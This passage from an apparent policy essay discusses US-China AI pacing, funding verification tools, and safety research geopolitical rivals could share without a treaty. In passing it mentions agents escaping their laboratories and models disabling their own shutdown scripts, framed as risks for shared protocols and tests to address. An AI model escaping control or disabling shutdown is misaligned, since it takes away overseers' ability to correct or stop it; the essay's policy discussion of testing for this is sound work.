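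The July statement by employees of leading AI companies addressed that fear. Supporting an international effort to make pacing possible is a more modest step than a pause, since a government could prepare to slow down and then decide against it. The signatories also had a financial reason to stay silent, because a slowdown could reduce the value of the shares that many AI employees own. Officials have good reason to take such testimony seriously, as the EPA did with catalytic converters. But the employees' expertise is in their own companies' technology, and they know no more than other people about whether China would keep a promise.

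The Institute for Progress proposes verification prizes that do not require an existing treaty, and it gives undecided governments a reason to act. Researchers need years to develop and test verification tools, but a serious accident could make both governments want an agreement within weeks. If the tools do not exist by then, the leaders will have to choose between trusting each other's word and doing nothing. Funding the tools now costs little compared with what companies spend on computing, and it does not commit either government to using them.

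One objection is that the tools could make a bad agreement more likely. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but according to Lim and Kok, he also wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. A government that shares this view might fear that a working meter would add to the pressure to accept a pause that China could still evade. Good testing against determined cheats would ease much of that concern by showing how much the meter misses. The stronger reason for doubt is that neither Trump nor Xi has said he wants a pause.

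### Research that rivals can share without a treaty

Rivals can cooperate on some safety research even if they never agree to any limits. The 2026 Singapore Consensus tries to identify such research. Its first edition, in 2025, divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests choosing among such projects by whether the work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. Verification and shared protocols do well on these criteria. A protocol might specify how a laboratory should shut down an escaped agent and what technical details it should send to the victim. Two governments could write such a protocol without showing each other their models.

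Testing methods, which Bessent wanted to share in Shenzhen, are a more mixed case. Sharing a method for checking whether a model disables its own shutdown script would protect both countries. A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon might reveal to a rival or a thief which steps are hardest. The two governments could exchange general procedures and keep the questions in weapons tests secret, much as American officials did when they described nuclear weapon locks.

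Each country can afford its own share of these projects, and neither has to punish the other for stopping. But companies already leave some safeguards unused, and a shared method has no effect until a laboratory in each country decides to spend time on it. Neither government has yet promised to require its companies to do so.
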